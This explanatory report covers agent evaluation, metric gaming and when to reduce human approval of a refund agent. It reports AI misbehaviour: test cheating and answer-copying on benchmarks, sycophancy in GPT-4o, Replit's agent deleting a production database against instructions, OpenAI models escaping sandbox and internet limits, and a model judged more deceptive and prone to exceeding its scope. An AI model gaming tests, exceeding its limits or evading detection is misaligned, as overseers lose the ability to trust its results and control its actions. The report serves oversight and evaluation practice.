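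Tuning a judge's prompt on a set of examples can inflate its agreement with human scores on that set. One judge's final prompt agreed with human scores on 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set. Part of that drop may be because the other labels came from a different source.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

An agent can also exploit a test while taking it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

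METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submission included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
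|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust.

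The true figure could be even lower than 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It judged the model not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

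A company that wants to know whether an agent will do a job properly is right to grade a run that breaks the rules as a failure. METR had difficulty because it wanted to measure what the model could do, and a run that cheats gives little information about that.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating resembles the adversarial mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this mechanism in its experiments because the models of 2022 were not capable enough. METR's post does not establish why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, so it is not evidence that training on test scores was the cause.

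The amount of detected cheating can also become an unreliable metric. METR warns that if future models misbehave less often in tests, they may simply have learned to avoid detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, because this training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

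A training signal and a live test can share the same weakness, as an older case from a chat model shows. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

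Before release, the offline test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test randomised users but measured outcomes such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. A model that had learned to earn approval would probably do well on these measures, so the test was not an independent check on the training signal. Randomisation can show that an update raised ratings without showing that the higher ratings reflect better answers.

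Two problems contributed to the failure. The offline tests had never measured sycophancy. OpenAI points out that user ratings were often useful, but they probably became less so once they helped to train the model. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later decided to add sycophancy tests and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the A/B results look good.

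### Targets for using AI tools

Some employers have set targets for how much their staff use AI. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in 2026 it began ranking employees by the number of tokens they consumed. *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting, says that some staff inflated their totals by using an in-house agent tool to automate unnecessary tasks. Employees call this "tokenmaxxing".

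Amazon said the totals did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway. A metric can therefore influence behaviour even without a formal reward. Wilkins adds in *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use* that some staff used the tool for personal tasks. Amazon replied that thousands of employees use it to automate repetitive work.

Amazon later changed its advice. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reported in late October that the company was urging engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results, and warning that excessive use could raise costs and complexity.

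A Meta employee created a similar ranking. According to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, it awarded badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard", and the top user averaged 281 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $281,000. The ranking has since been taken down.

The reports show that some employees inflated their usage, but not how many did, what share of the tokens was wasted or whether productivity changed. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous staff.

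Supporters argue that the aim is to make people familiar with a new technology. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, told the Wall Street Journal that everyone should be tokenmaxxing. If the goal is to get people to try a tool, a weekly-use target is a reasonable proxy. Employees can meet it with one short request and then have no reason to inflate their usage. A ranking by tokens gives them a reason to keep using more, because there is always somebody to overtake.

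Token use was always a poor measure of productivity, because an efficient developer may need fewer tokens for the same work. It may have shown managers roughly who was using the tools, but it became less reliable even for that once employees started competing on it.

### Whether every target ruins its metric

These cases seem to support the strong claim that any metric becomes useless once it is a target. That conclusion needs four premises:

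1. The metric differs from the goal.
2. There are ways to raise the metric without serving the goal, and they cost less than honest improvement.
3. The pressure is strong enough for people or an optimiser to find and use them.
4. Nobody checks the goal closely enough to notice and respond.

Nearly every metric differs from its goal, but it can still be useful. In the example with 20 versions of varying quality, the winning version's score was 4.3 points too high, but choosing that version still improved the agent.

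Some metrics are much harder to game than others. An employee can raise a token count with one pointless request, but faking a refund is much harder when the retailer matches it against both the returned item and the bank's record of the payment. This is why Wahi's conclusion is narrower than the strong claim. He argues that an optimiser tends to satisfy a reward signal instead of the true objective when the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy than the objective.

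Optimisation pressure on a metric depends on the size of the reward and the number of attempts. An engineer who compares two versions once a month is unlikely to find an obscure fault in a grader. An automated loop is more likely to find it because it may test thousands of versions.

Some metrics remain informative when people or agents optimise them. On Wahi's largest test set, optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser could see and by 10.5 points on 19 it could not. The second gain is only two cases, and the same kind of judge graded both groups, so a shared grading error could have raised both scores. METR's maintainer reviews of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark developers had long tried to do well on, provide stronger evidence. The benchmark's scores were too high, but maintainers were still far more likely to accept a change that had passed the tests than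 one that had failed.

Checking outcomes helps only if gaming stops being profitable. Suppose a vendor earns $1 for every resolution by the refund agent, and the retailer checks a random 2% of them. If the vendor repays only $1 for each false resolution that staff find, it loses an average of 2 cents on each one it claims and keeps the other 98. The retailer would have to charge $50 for each false resolution it finds to remove the profit.

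A better contract would apply the sample's result to the whole bill. If staff check 200 of 10,000 resolutions and find that 30 (15%) are false, the retailer pays for 8,500. On average, a false resolution then earns the vendor nothing, as long as the vendor cannot predict which conversations staff will check and staff can recognise false resolutions.

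## When a good record justifies more autonomy

The retailer's management wants to end staff approval because the refund agent has done well so far. Written out as an argument, its case looks like this:

1. The agent has done well in tests and under staff approval.
2. Future requests will resemble those it has already handled.
3. It has handled enough requests for serious failures to show up.
4. The good results come from the agent and not from staff who correct it.
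5. Customers, fraudsters and staff will behave the same way once approval ends.
6. The agent behaves in tests as it does in service.
7. The agent will therefore do acceptably well without approval.

The retailer's records can support the first statement even if one of the next five is false. Whether a result is acceptable also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how well people would do the same work.

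### Which requests the record covers

Live requests are better evidence here than test tasks because real customers wrote them. But a record from April to June misses the Christmas presents that people return in January, often without a receipt. Some types of request may also be rare even in a large record. Among 30,000 requests, perhaps only 60 involve an order paid for partly with a gift card. Management should count each type separately and give the agent more autonomy only for the types it has handled often.

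The record also covers only one version of the agent. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US standards institute NIST by Rabanser, Kapoor and three others, advises organisations to retest their agents at regular intervals, because suppliers often update the models behind them.

### How many clean runs are enough

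Suppose the agent pays the wrong person with probability *p* on each request, and the requests are independent. The probability that *n* requests include no such payment is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

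*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At the retailer's volume of 10,000 requests a day, it gives:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the record cannot show this. The bound for the 60 gift-card orders is 5%, however many other requests the agent has handled. The Princeton researchers expect high-stakes autonomous work to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. A company would need 3,000 clean runs to demonstrate the lower figure and 300,000 to demonstrate the higher one.

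If the record contains one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. Restarting the count after a failure makes sense only if engineers have changed the agent, and they should then also test whether the change fixed the fault. If a team restarted the count after every failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time would reach 300 clean runs in a row after about 1,900 requests on average, which is less than five hours of the retailer's traffic.

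The absence of a reported failure is weaker evidence of reliability when reviewers miss some failures. If an agent makes a wrong payment with probability *p* in each run and reviewers catch 80% of wrong payments, the chance of observing one in a given run is 0.8*p*. After 300 runs with no observed failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1.25%, compared with 1% if reviewers caught every wrong payment.

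### When failures come together

The rule of three is too optimistic when failures are correlated. Suppose the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 test tasks. If every attempt at a task ends the same way, the ten attempts provide no more information than one, and the bound is about 10%.

Most cases lie between the two extremes. If *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs at the same task, a common approximation for the effective number of runs is:

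*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, which gives a bound of 5.5%.

Failures in live traffic can also cluster. A badly written promotion might cause 400 wrong refunds in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year. The yearly average would be about one in 9,000 requests, but the retailer would have paid all 400 refunds before anyone read the first complaint. It could collect 30,000 clean runs in three ordinary days and learn almost nothing about how often such events happen. If each day counts as one observation, three clean days are compatible with such failures on as many as 63% of days.

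### Severity and reversibility

A failure rate becomes useful for a decision once the retailer knows what each failure costs and how much of the loss it can recover:

expected loss = frequency × loss each time × share not recovered

For three invented mistakes, the calculation might give:

| Mistake | Frequency | Loss each time | Share recovered | Loss per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much store credit | 1% | $10 | 90% | $100 |
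| Too large a refund to the customer's card | 0.5% | $30 | 50% | $750 |
| Refund to a stranger | 0.01% | $200 | 0% | $200 |

Mistaken store credit is the most frequent error but costs the least, because the retailer can cancel unspent credit. For refunds to strangers, the table uses the upper bound on the error rate after 30,000 clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1% and the possible loss is $20,000. The dollar figures also leave out some harm, such as the effect on a customer whose money and address went to somebody else.

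### How much of the record belongs to the reviewers

Suppose 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong and staff catch 80% of the errors. The retailer then pays a wrong refund on 5% × 20%, or 1%, of proposals, and this is the error rate management sees if it looks only at payments. Without staff approval, the rate would be 5%, and wrong refunds per 10,000 proposals would rise from 100 to 500, although the agent would be no worse.

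The retailer can work out the agent's own error rate if it has kept the rejected proposals. Here staff reject 4% of proposals and catch 80% of the wrong ones, so the agent's error rate is 4% / 0.8, or 5%. The catch rate has to come from a separate check, such as adding proposals with known faults to the queue. If staff sometimes reject correct proposals, a second reviewer has to exclude those from the 4% before the calculation.

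A high approval rate is even harder to interpret, because it can come from a good agent or from inattentive staff:

| | Alert staff, better agent | Tired staff, worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 1.25% | 5% |
| Share of them that staff catch | 80% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong refunds paid with approval | 0.25% | 4% |
| Wrong refunds paid without approval | 1.25% | 5% |

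A rising approval rate can be misleading. If the agent keeps making mistakes in 5% of its proposals while the share of those mistakes that staff catch falls from 80% to 20%, the approval rate rises from 96% to 99%, and management may conclude that the agent has improved.

In both columns, ending approval adds one percentage point of errors, which is the share of proposals that staff correctly reject. That share shows how much approval helps at present, but not how much approval would help if staff were more alert, or whether the agent is good enough to work alone.

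The software developer Simon Willison considers fatigue a serious problem when people must constantly approve a coding agent's actions. He argues that having them click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, and he prefers a mode that lets more actions through automatically. This is an experienced user's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the arithmetic above. The retailer could also ask staff to approve only the refunds where a mistake would be expensive.

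### What may change when approval ends

Fraudsters have little reason to try a trick that staff will probably notice. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day while staff approve its payments. One request a day comes from an impostor, and the agent believes one impostor in five, so it proposes a payment to an impostor about once every five days. If staff stop checking, word spreads and impostors grow to one request in 100, the agent will pay 20 of them a day. The agent is as easy to deceive as before, but its old record comes from a time when few people were trying.

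Honest customers may change their behaviour too, for example by asking for exceptions once they learn that the agent sometimes grants them. Staff who no longer see ordinary refunds may become worse at recognising unusual ones. The retailer cannot measure these effects with data from the approval period, so it has to try the new arrangement on a small scale.

An agent could also behave better in tests than in deployment if it has learned to avoid detection, as METR warned. The retailer can look for a difference by copying a sample of live requests into its test environment and comparing how often the agent breaks a rule in each. If the agent skips the identity check in 2% of live conversations but almost never in the copies, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

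### How people relax supervision in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how much freedom people give to agents, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Some of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks users to approve each action unless they turn on automatic approval. The rest was a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

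As Claude Code users gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

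Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat as many new users joined. The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

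Anthropic interprets these patterns as users changing how they supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but an interruption rate of 9% does not show whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns. Longer turns give users more time to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. People who had bad results may also have quit long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users are probably those the agent served well.

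Anthropic draws the bolder conclusion that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls this a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even very long turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how difficult a task is and the second measures how long the agent works. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which few companies would accept for unsupervised work.

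Anthropic's internal data are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the users worked for the company that made the agent.

The sample of tool calls seems only partly reassuring. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Claude made these classifications too, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. Human involvement was also lower on the most complex work (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%), although mistakes in complex work are often harder to find.

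Tool calls are also a poor unit for judging risk. If the refund agent makes ten calls per request and only the last one issues the refund, just 10% of its calls are hard to reverse, but every request it grants pays out money. The 0.8% of sampled calls that were irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 actions.

Usage data of this kind can show what people allow agents to do and how often they step in, but not whether they were right to allow it, because nobody compared the quality of similar work done with and without approval.

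Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because it expects this to add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks the requirements should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agents that an approval rule would slow down, but its argument is reasonable for software, which developers can test before release. The argument applies less well to refunds, because nobody can interrupt a payment once it has gone out. The retailer could hold each payment for an hour so that someone has time to intervene.

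### Three decisions about how far to trust an agent

The first case is Rabanser and colleagues' example of Replit's coding agent, which seemed capable in internal tests but deleted a production database in July 2025 against its instructions. A high success rate on programming tasks is weak evidence that an agent will obey a prohibition. The agent also had enough access to delete live data. An instruction only makes deletion less likely, but removing that access would have prevented it, whatever the agent's success rate.

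OpenAI discovered its problem earlier, while only its own staff were using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour, which appeared only in limited, monitored internal use. In one case, the model got around the restrictions of its isolated environment and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only internally. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

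The persistence that made the model useful also made the failures possible. OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The refund agent could do something similar by splitting a $200 refund into four $50 payments, each below the limit for automatic approval.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

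The replay supports only a limited return. It used situations that had already occurred, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so it was not a fresh test. The post also omits the share of bad actions caught and the number of sessions since the return, so readers cannot apply the rule of three. One action's low severity rating seems to depend partly on luck, because the command would have stopped every process that the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out before it ran.

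In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more inclined to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that it performed worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but that improvement did not guarantee that the next version would be at least as good.

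Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI measured scope and honest reporting separately, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on them. In a single average, the gain on laziness could have offset these shortfalls and led OpenAI to release the model.

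These reports don't show how large the differences were, or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results. Nor can anyone find out what the model would have done in use. Failures eventually reveal that a company released an agent too early, but no comparable evidence appears if it holds back a safe one.

The three cases differ most in who was exposed when the problem came to light. In the Replit case, it was a user with live data. In the July case, it was mostly OpenAI's own staff, though one result reached the public. Tests found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but only because OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that went wrong. Monitored internal use had revealed weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for.

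### What it costs to keep approval

Management can reasonably argue against requiring approval, because it takes money and time and staff also make mistakes. Suppose approval costs $1 per proposal, or $10,000 for 10,000 proposals. In the earlier example, it prevents 400 wrong refunds, so it pays for itself only if a wrong refund costs the retailer more than $25 on average, after anything the retailer recovers.

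Staff may also reject correct proposals. If they reject 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, 190 customers don't get money they are owed. If each of these mistakes costs the retailer $20 in complaints and lost business, approval costs another $3,800, and the break-even loss rises from $25 to $34.50. Customers are also worse off when they wait a day for a refund they could have had in a minute, even if the harm never appears in the retailer's accounts.

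Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This is true where its failures are serious and people do better. But if the retailer's staff, working alone, got 12% of refunds wrong, an agent that got 10% wrong would be an improvement, provided its mistakes were no more serious than theirs. The retailer should compare the agent with its current staff on the same requests.

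Waiting also means that people who would have benefited from the agent go without it for longer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's customers waited nearly two months for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. A delay is easier to justify when a company uses it to fix a specific fault or to gather evidence that could change its decision. If the retailer keeps requiring approval for another six months but records only the approval rate, it will pay for six months of checking and learn little.

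### Expanding autonomy one action at a time

The retailer does not have to choose between approving everything and approving nothing. It can set a different rule for each type of action:

| Action | If the agent is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The customer loses money she is owed, but can appeal | Already automatic, so staff should start checking a sample |
| Issue up to $20 in store credit | The retailer can cancel unspent credit | First to become automatic |
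| Refund up to $50 to the card that paid | The retailer may recover part of it | Automatic later, with a one-hour hold |
| Refund more than $50 | The loss is larger | Staff approve |
| Refund to a different card | The money is probably gone, and impostors will ask for this | Staff approve |

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. For the retailer, the size of the increase depends on the share of mistakes staff catch. If the retailer will accept wrong payments on 1% of proposals and staff catch 80% of mistakes, the agent may be wrong on 5% of proposals, because 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%. Without staff approval, it may be wrong on only 1%. A record that was good enough for supervised work may therefore fall well short of the requirement for unsupervised work.

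Before making any action automatic, the retailer can run the agent in shadow operation, where the agent's decisions have no effect and the existing process continues. For a random sample of 3,000 requests, staff would decide each case without seeing what the agent proposed. Suppose they disagree with the agent on 180 requests, and a second reviewer finds that the agent was wrong on 150 and the staff on 30. The agent's error rate is then about 5% and the staff's about 1%, plus any mistakes they share. This test measures the agent's performance separately from the reviewers' and compares it with that of staff doing the same work. It does not show how fraudsters will react to automatic decisions, because staff still make every payment decision.

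To learn about those reactions, the retailer needs a small release. It could let the agent pay 100 low-value refunds a day to randomly chosen customers. This would limit the damage but measure rare failures slowly, since collecting 30,000 clean runs would take 300 days. The retailer can measure some failures faster while staff still approve the refunds. For example, software can compare the recipient of every proposed refund with the order record, which covers 30,000 proposals within days. The small release would then mainly test what changes when people know that nobody approves the payments.

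The retailer should write down its thresholds before seeing any results. The Princeton University submission recommends thresholds for all four dimensions of reliability before an agent moves from isolated tests to production, with stricter ones for an agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies that treat good reliability scores as sufficient could use them to justify a premature release. An agent that passes the thresholds should therefore gain only the next small step in autonomy and still need approval for some actions.

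The conditions for restoring staff approval need to be equally definite. Suppose the retailer accepts an error rate of 2% on low-value refunds. Staff check 200 random automatic payments a week, and approval returns if nine or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, approval will return in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, the weekly chance is about two-thirds, so the retailer will probably notice within a fortnight. Approval should also return immediately after a single refund to a stranger, because the record that justified automatic payments contained none.

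The speed of the response matters as much as the threshold. Mint reports that when an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training in September 2026, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The refund agent handles about 100 requests in 15 minutes and more than 1,000 in two and a half hours. Software should therefore restore the approval requirement automatically when it detects a serious failure, and people can discuss the cause afterwards.

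A spending limit protects the retailer from failures it has not foreseen. If automatic refunds cannot exceed $5,000 a day in total, a faulty promotion cannot cost more than that before staff look at it. A limit per customer would stop the agent from splitting a large refund into small ones. The one-hour hold gives the retailer a way to undo an action, which the Princeton submission describes as especially important when no person checks the action first.

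These arrangements work only if the retailer keeps enough trained staff to take over again. If it dismisses the people who approve refunds as soon as the agent passes its first threshold, restoring human approval will leave several thousand customers waiting, and management will be reluctant to do it. Some of those staff can grade a random sample of automatic refunds, which replaces the grades the retailer loses when human approval ends. A new version of the agent should go back to shadow operation and qualify for its permissions again, though its trial can be shorter if it makes the same decisions as the old version on nearly all requests.

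## How teams improve agents and keep their tests informative

If the refund agent makes too many mistakes to work without approval, the retailer's engineers have to find the causes, fix them and test whether the fixes worked. Most published advice on how to do this comes from experience, not from experiments that compare methods. The fullest accounts are Anthropic's guide and hamel.dev's *AI Evals*. *AI Evals* describes its answers as opinions about what usually works, and its authors have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers.

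### One improvement cycle

The engineers start by collecting trajectories to read. Complaints help them find bad ones quickly but miss problems that customers don't report, such as overpayments. hamel.dev therefore recommends including some random trajectories in every batch. Only the random ones show how common an error is.

An expert in the returns policy reads each trajectory and notes the first thing that went wrong. If the agent picks the wrong order, it will probably also calculate the wrong amount and send a wrong confirmation. Fixing the choice of order would remove all three errors. The expert should annotate at least 30 trajectories before a model suggests similar cases, because early suggestions can bias the expert's judgement. The expert keeps reading, usually past 100 trajectories, until no new kinds of error appear.

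This advice comes from experience, but experiments support leaving the job to experts for now. *FALAT* (2026), an automated method for finding the decisive error in a failed run, identified the right step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. *ReCast* (2026) had three leading models each identify the step that caused the failure in 1,496 runs. All three chose the same step in only 766 runs, and 384 needed manual review.

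The engineers then group the errors and estimate what each group costs. Suppose the experts read 600 random trajectories and find 30 wrong decisions:

| First error | Cases in 600 | Per 10,000 requests | Average loss | Loss per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the wrong order | 12 | 200 | $8 | $1,600 |
| Miscalculated the return deadline | 9 | 150 | $20 | $3,000 |
| Ignored a discount | 6 | 100 | $12 | $1,200 |
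| Chose a card not used for the purchase | 3 | 50 | $100 | $5,000 |

The rarest error appears to cost the most, but three cases are consistent with a rate anywhere from 10 to 145 per 10,000 requests. Software can measure the rate by comparing the card in every proposed refund with the order record. For rare errors that code can't identify directly, hamel.dev suggests searching for trajectories with signs that often accompany them, such as repeated tool calls, and reading those trajectories.

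The engineers then change one thing and test again. If they change the tools, the instructions and the model together, a better score won't show which change helped, or whether any did harm. In about 50 rounds of automated prompt changes, Wahi's software reversed six because the pass rate had fallen, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that changes harnesses automatically, raised scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. One combination lost 14 points midway, after several edits of the same type, and recovered two rounds later. These scores are pass@2, which counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, so they are weak evidence of greater reliability.

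### Capability, regression and held-out tasks

Anthropic separates tests by purpose. Capability tests contain tasks the agent still struggles with, so they start with a low pass rate and leave room to improve. Regression tests contain tasks it already solves, so their pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once the agent solves a capability task reliably, the task moves to the regression set.

A held-out set contains tasks that nobody uses to improve the agent. For the retailer, the three sets might work like this:

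| Set | Contents | Who sees the tasks | When a task leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hard requests and recent failures | All engineers | The agent solves it reliably |
| Regression | Solved tasks and repaired faults | All engineers | The policy changes, or the test costs more than it is worth |
| Held-out | A random sample of recent requests | One person outside the team | An engineer has seen its details |

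Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. A set this small can detect only large effects. If a change breaks no tasks, it has to fix at least six for the improvement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level under McNemar's exact test.

The tasks should cover both sides of a decision. When Anthropic built tests for web search, it included questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory, because testing only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The retailer likewise needs both requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse.

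A low score can also come from a faulty test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic made these changes together, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic advises checking the task first when a strong model fails it in all of many attempts.

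Even a sound regression set produces occasional failures. If an agent has a 99.5% chance of passing each of 200 tasks, it will fail at least one in about 63% of test rounds, even though nothing has changed. Engineers should rerun a failed task several times before they look for a cause.

The two guides disagree about when to write tests and when to retire them. Anthropic recommends writing tests for abilities that the agent doesn't have yet. hamel.dev generally advises against this, except for definite rules, because teams can't predict how a language model will fail. hamel.dev also suggests retiring expensive tests that the agent always passes, while Anthropic keeps running solved tasks to check that the agent can still do them. Neither guide supports its advice with an experiment. The retailer could write tests for its identity rules before launch, base its other tests on errors it observes,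 and keep the cheap code checks for as long as the rules apply.

Wahi's procedure for held-out tasks is stricter than either guide's. Software splits the tasks once, hides the held-out ones from the models that propose changes, and releases only the overall pass rate on the held-out tasks. Wahi skips the held-out set when there are fewer than 20 tasks in total, because a single held-out task would then change the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. The retailer should also limit how often it looks at the held-out score, for example to once per release candidate, because engineers who repeatedly use that score to choose versions are tuning on it.

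Held-out tasks also go out of date as products and customers change. The retailer could replace them every quarter and run the same agent on both the old and new sets. The difference between the two scores estimates the effect of the new tasks, which the retailer can then separate from changes in the agent.

Test answers must be hidden from the agent as well as from the engineers. In early tests without a sandbox, Wahi's agents found saved result files and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 tasks in one contract set, compared with 68.1% when they couldn't reach the files. The copying was discovered because they passed a faulty task that required them to object to an ordinary full stop. No agent would have done that without seeing the answer. Wahi now deliberately includes an impossible task in each set and investigates any perfect score.

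### Which remedy fits which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What remains, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer tool interface | Wrong field, unit or format | Wrong decisions in the right format |
| Code check before an action | Breaches of rules that code can express | Cases that need judgement, and valid actions blocked by mistake |
| Retry | Occasional failures that a check detects | Failures the agent repeats every time |
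| Second model's review | Errors of reasoning or wording | Errors both models make, and extra model calls |
| Abstaining and handing over to staff | Requests the agent handles badly | Staff time and waiting |
| Narrower permissions | Damage from unforeseen errors | The errors themselves, and useful work the agent can no longer do |

Interfaces work best when software can enforce their rules. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production interfaces in which 44 of 61 rules written only in prose failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that software could check. The retailer's refund tool could reject any amount above the purchase price and return an error that explains why. Clear errors matter because agents often overlook problems. On the benchmark in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), the failures of agents with unreliable tools came more from missing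 anomalies and recovering poorly than from making too few tool calls.

For the wrong-card error, the best remedy is code that blocks any refund to a card that doesn't match the order record. For miscalculated deadlines, the engineers could give the agent a tool that calculates the date, and neither change requires another model.

#### Retries

A retry helps only if something detects that the first attempt failed. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a checker orders one retry whenever it flags an attempt. It flags a share *d* of failed attempts and a share *f* of good ones. The final success rate is:

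*p*(1 − *f*) + [*pf* + (1 − *p*)*d*]*p* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *f*)

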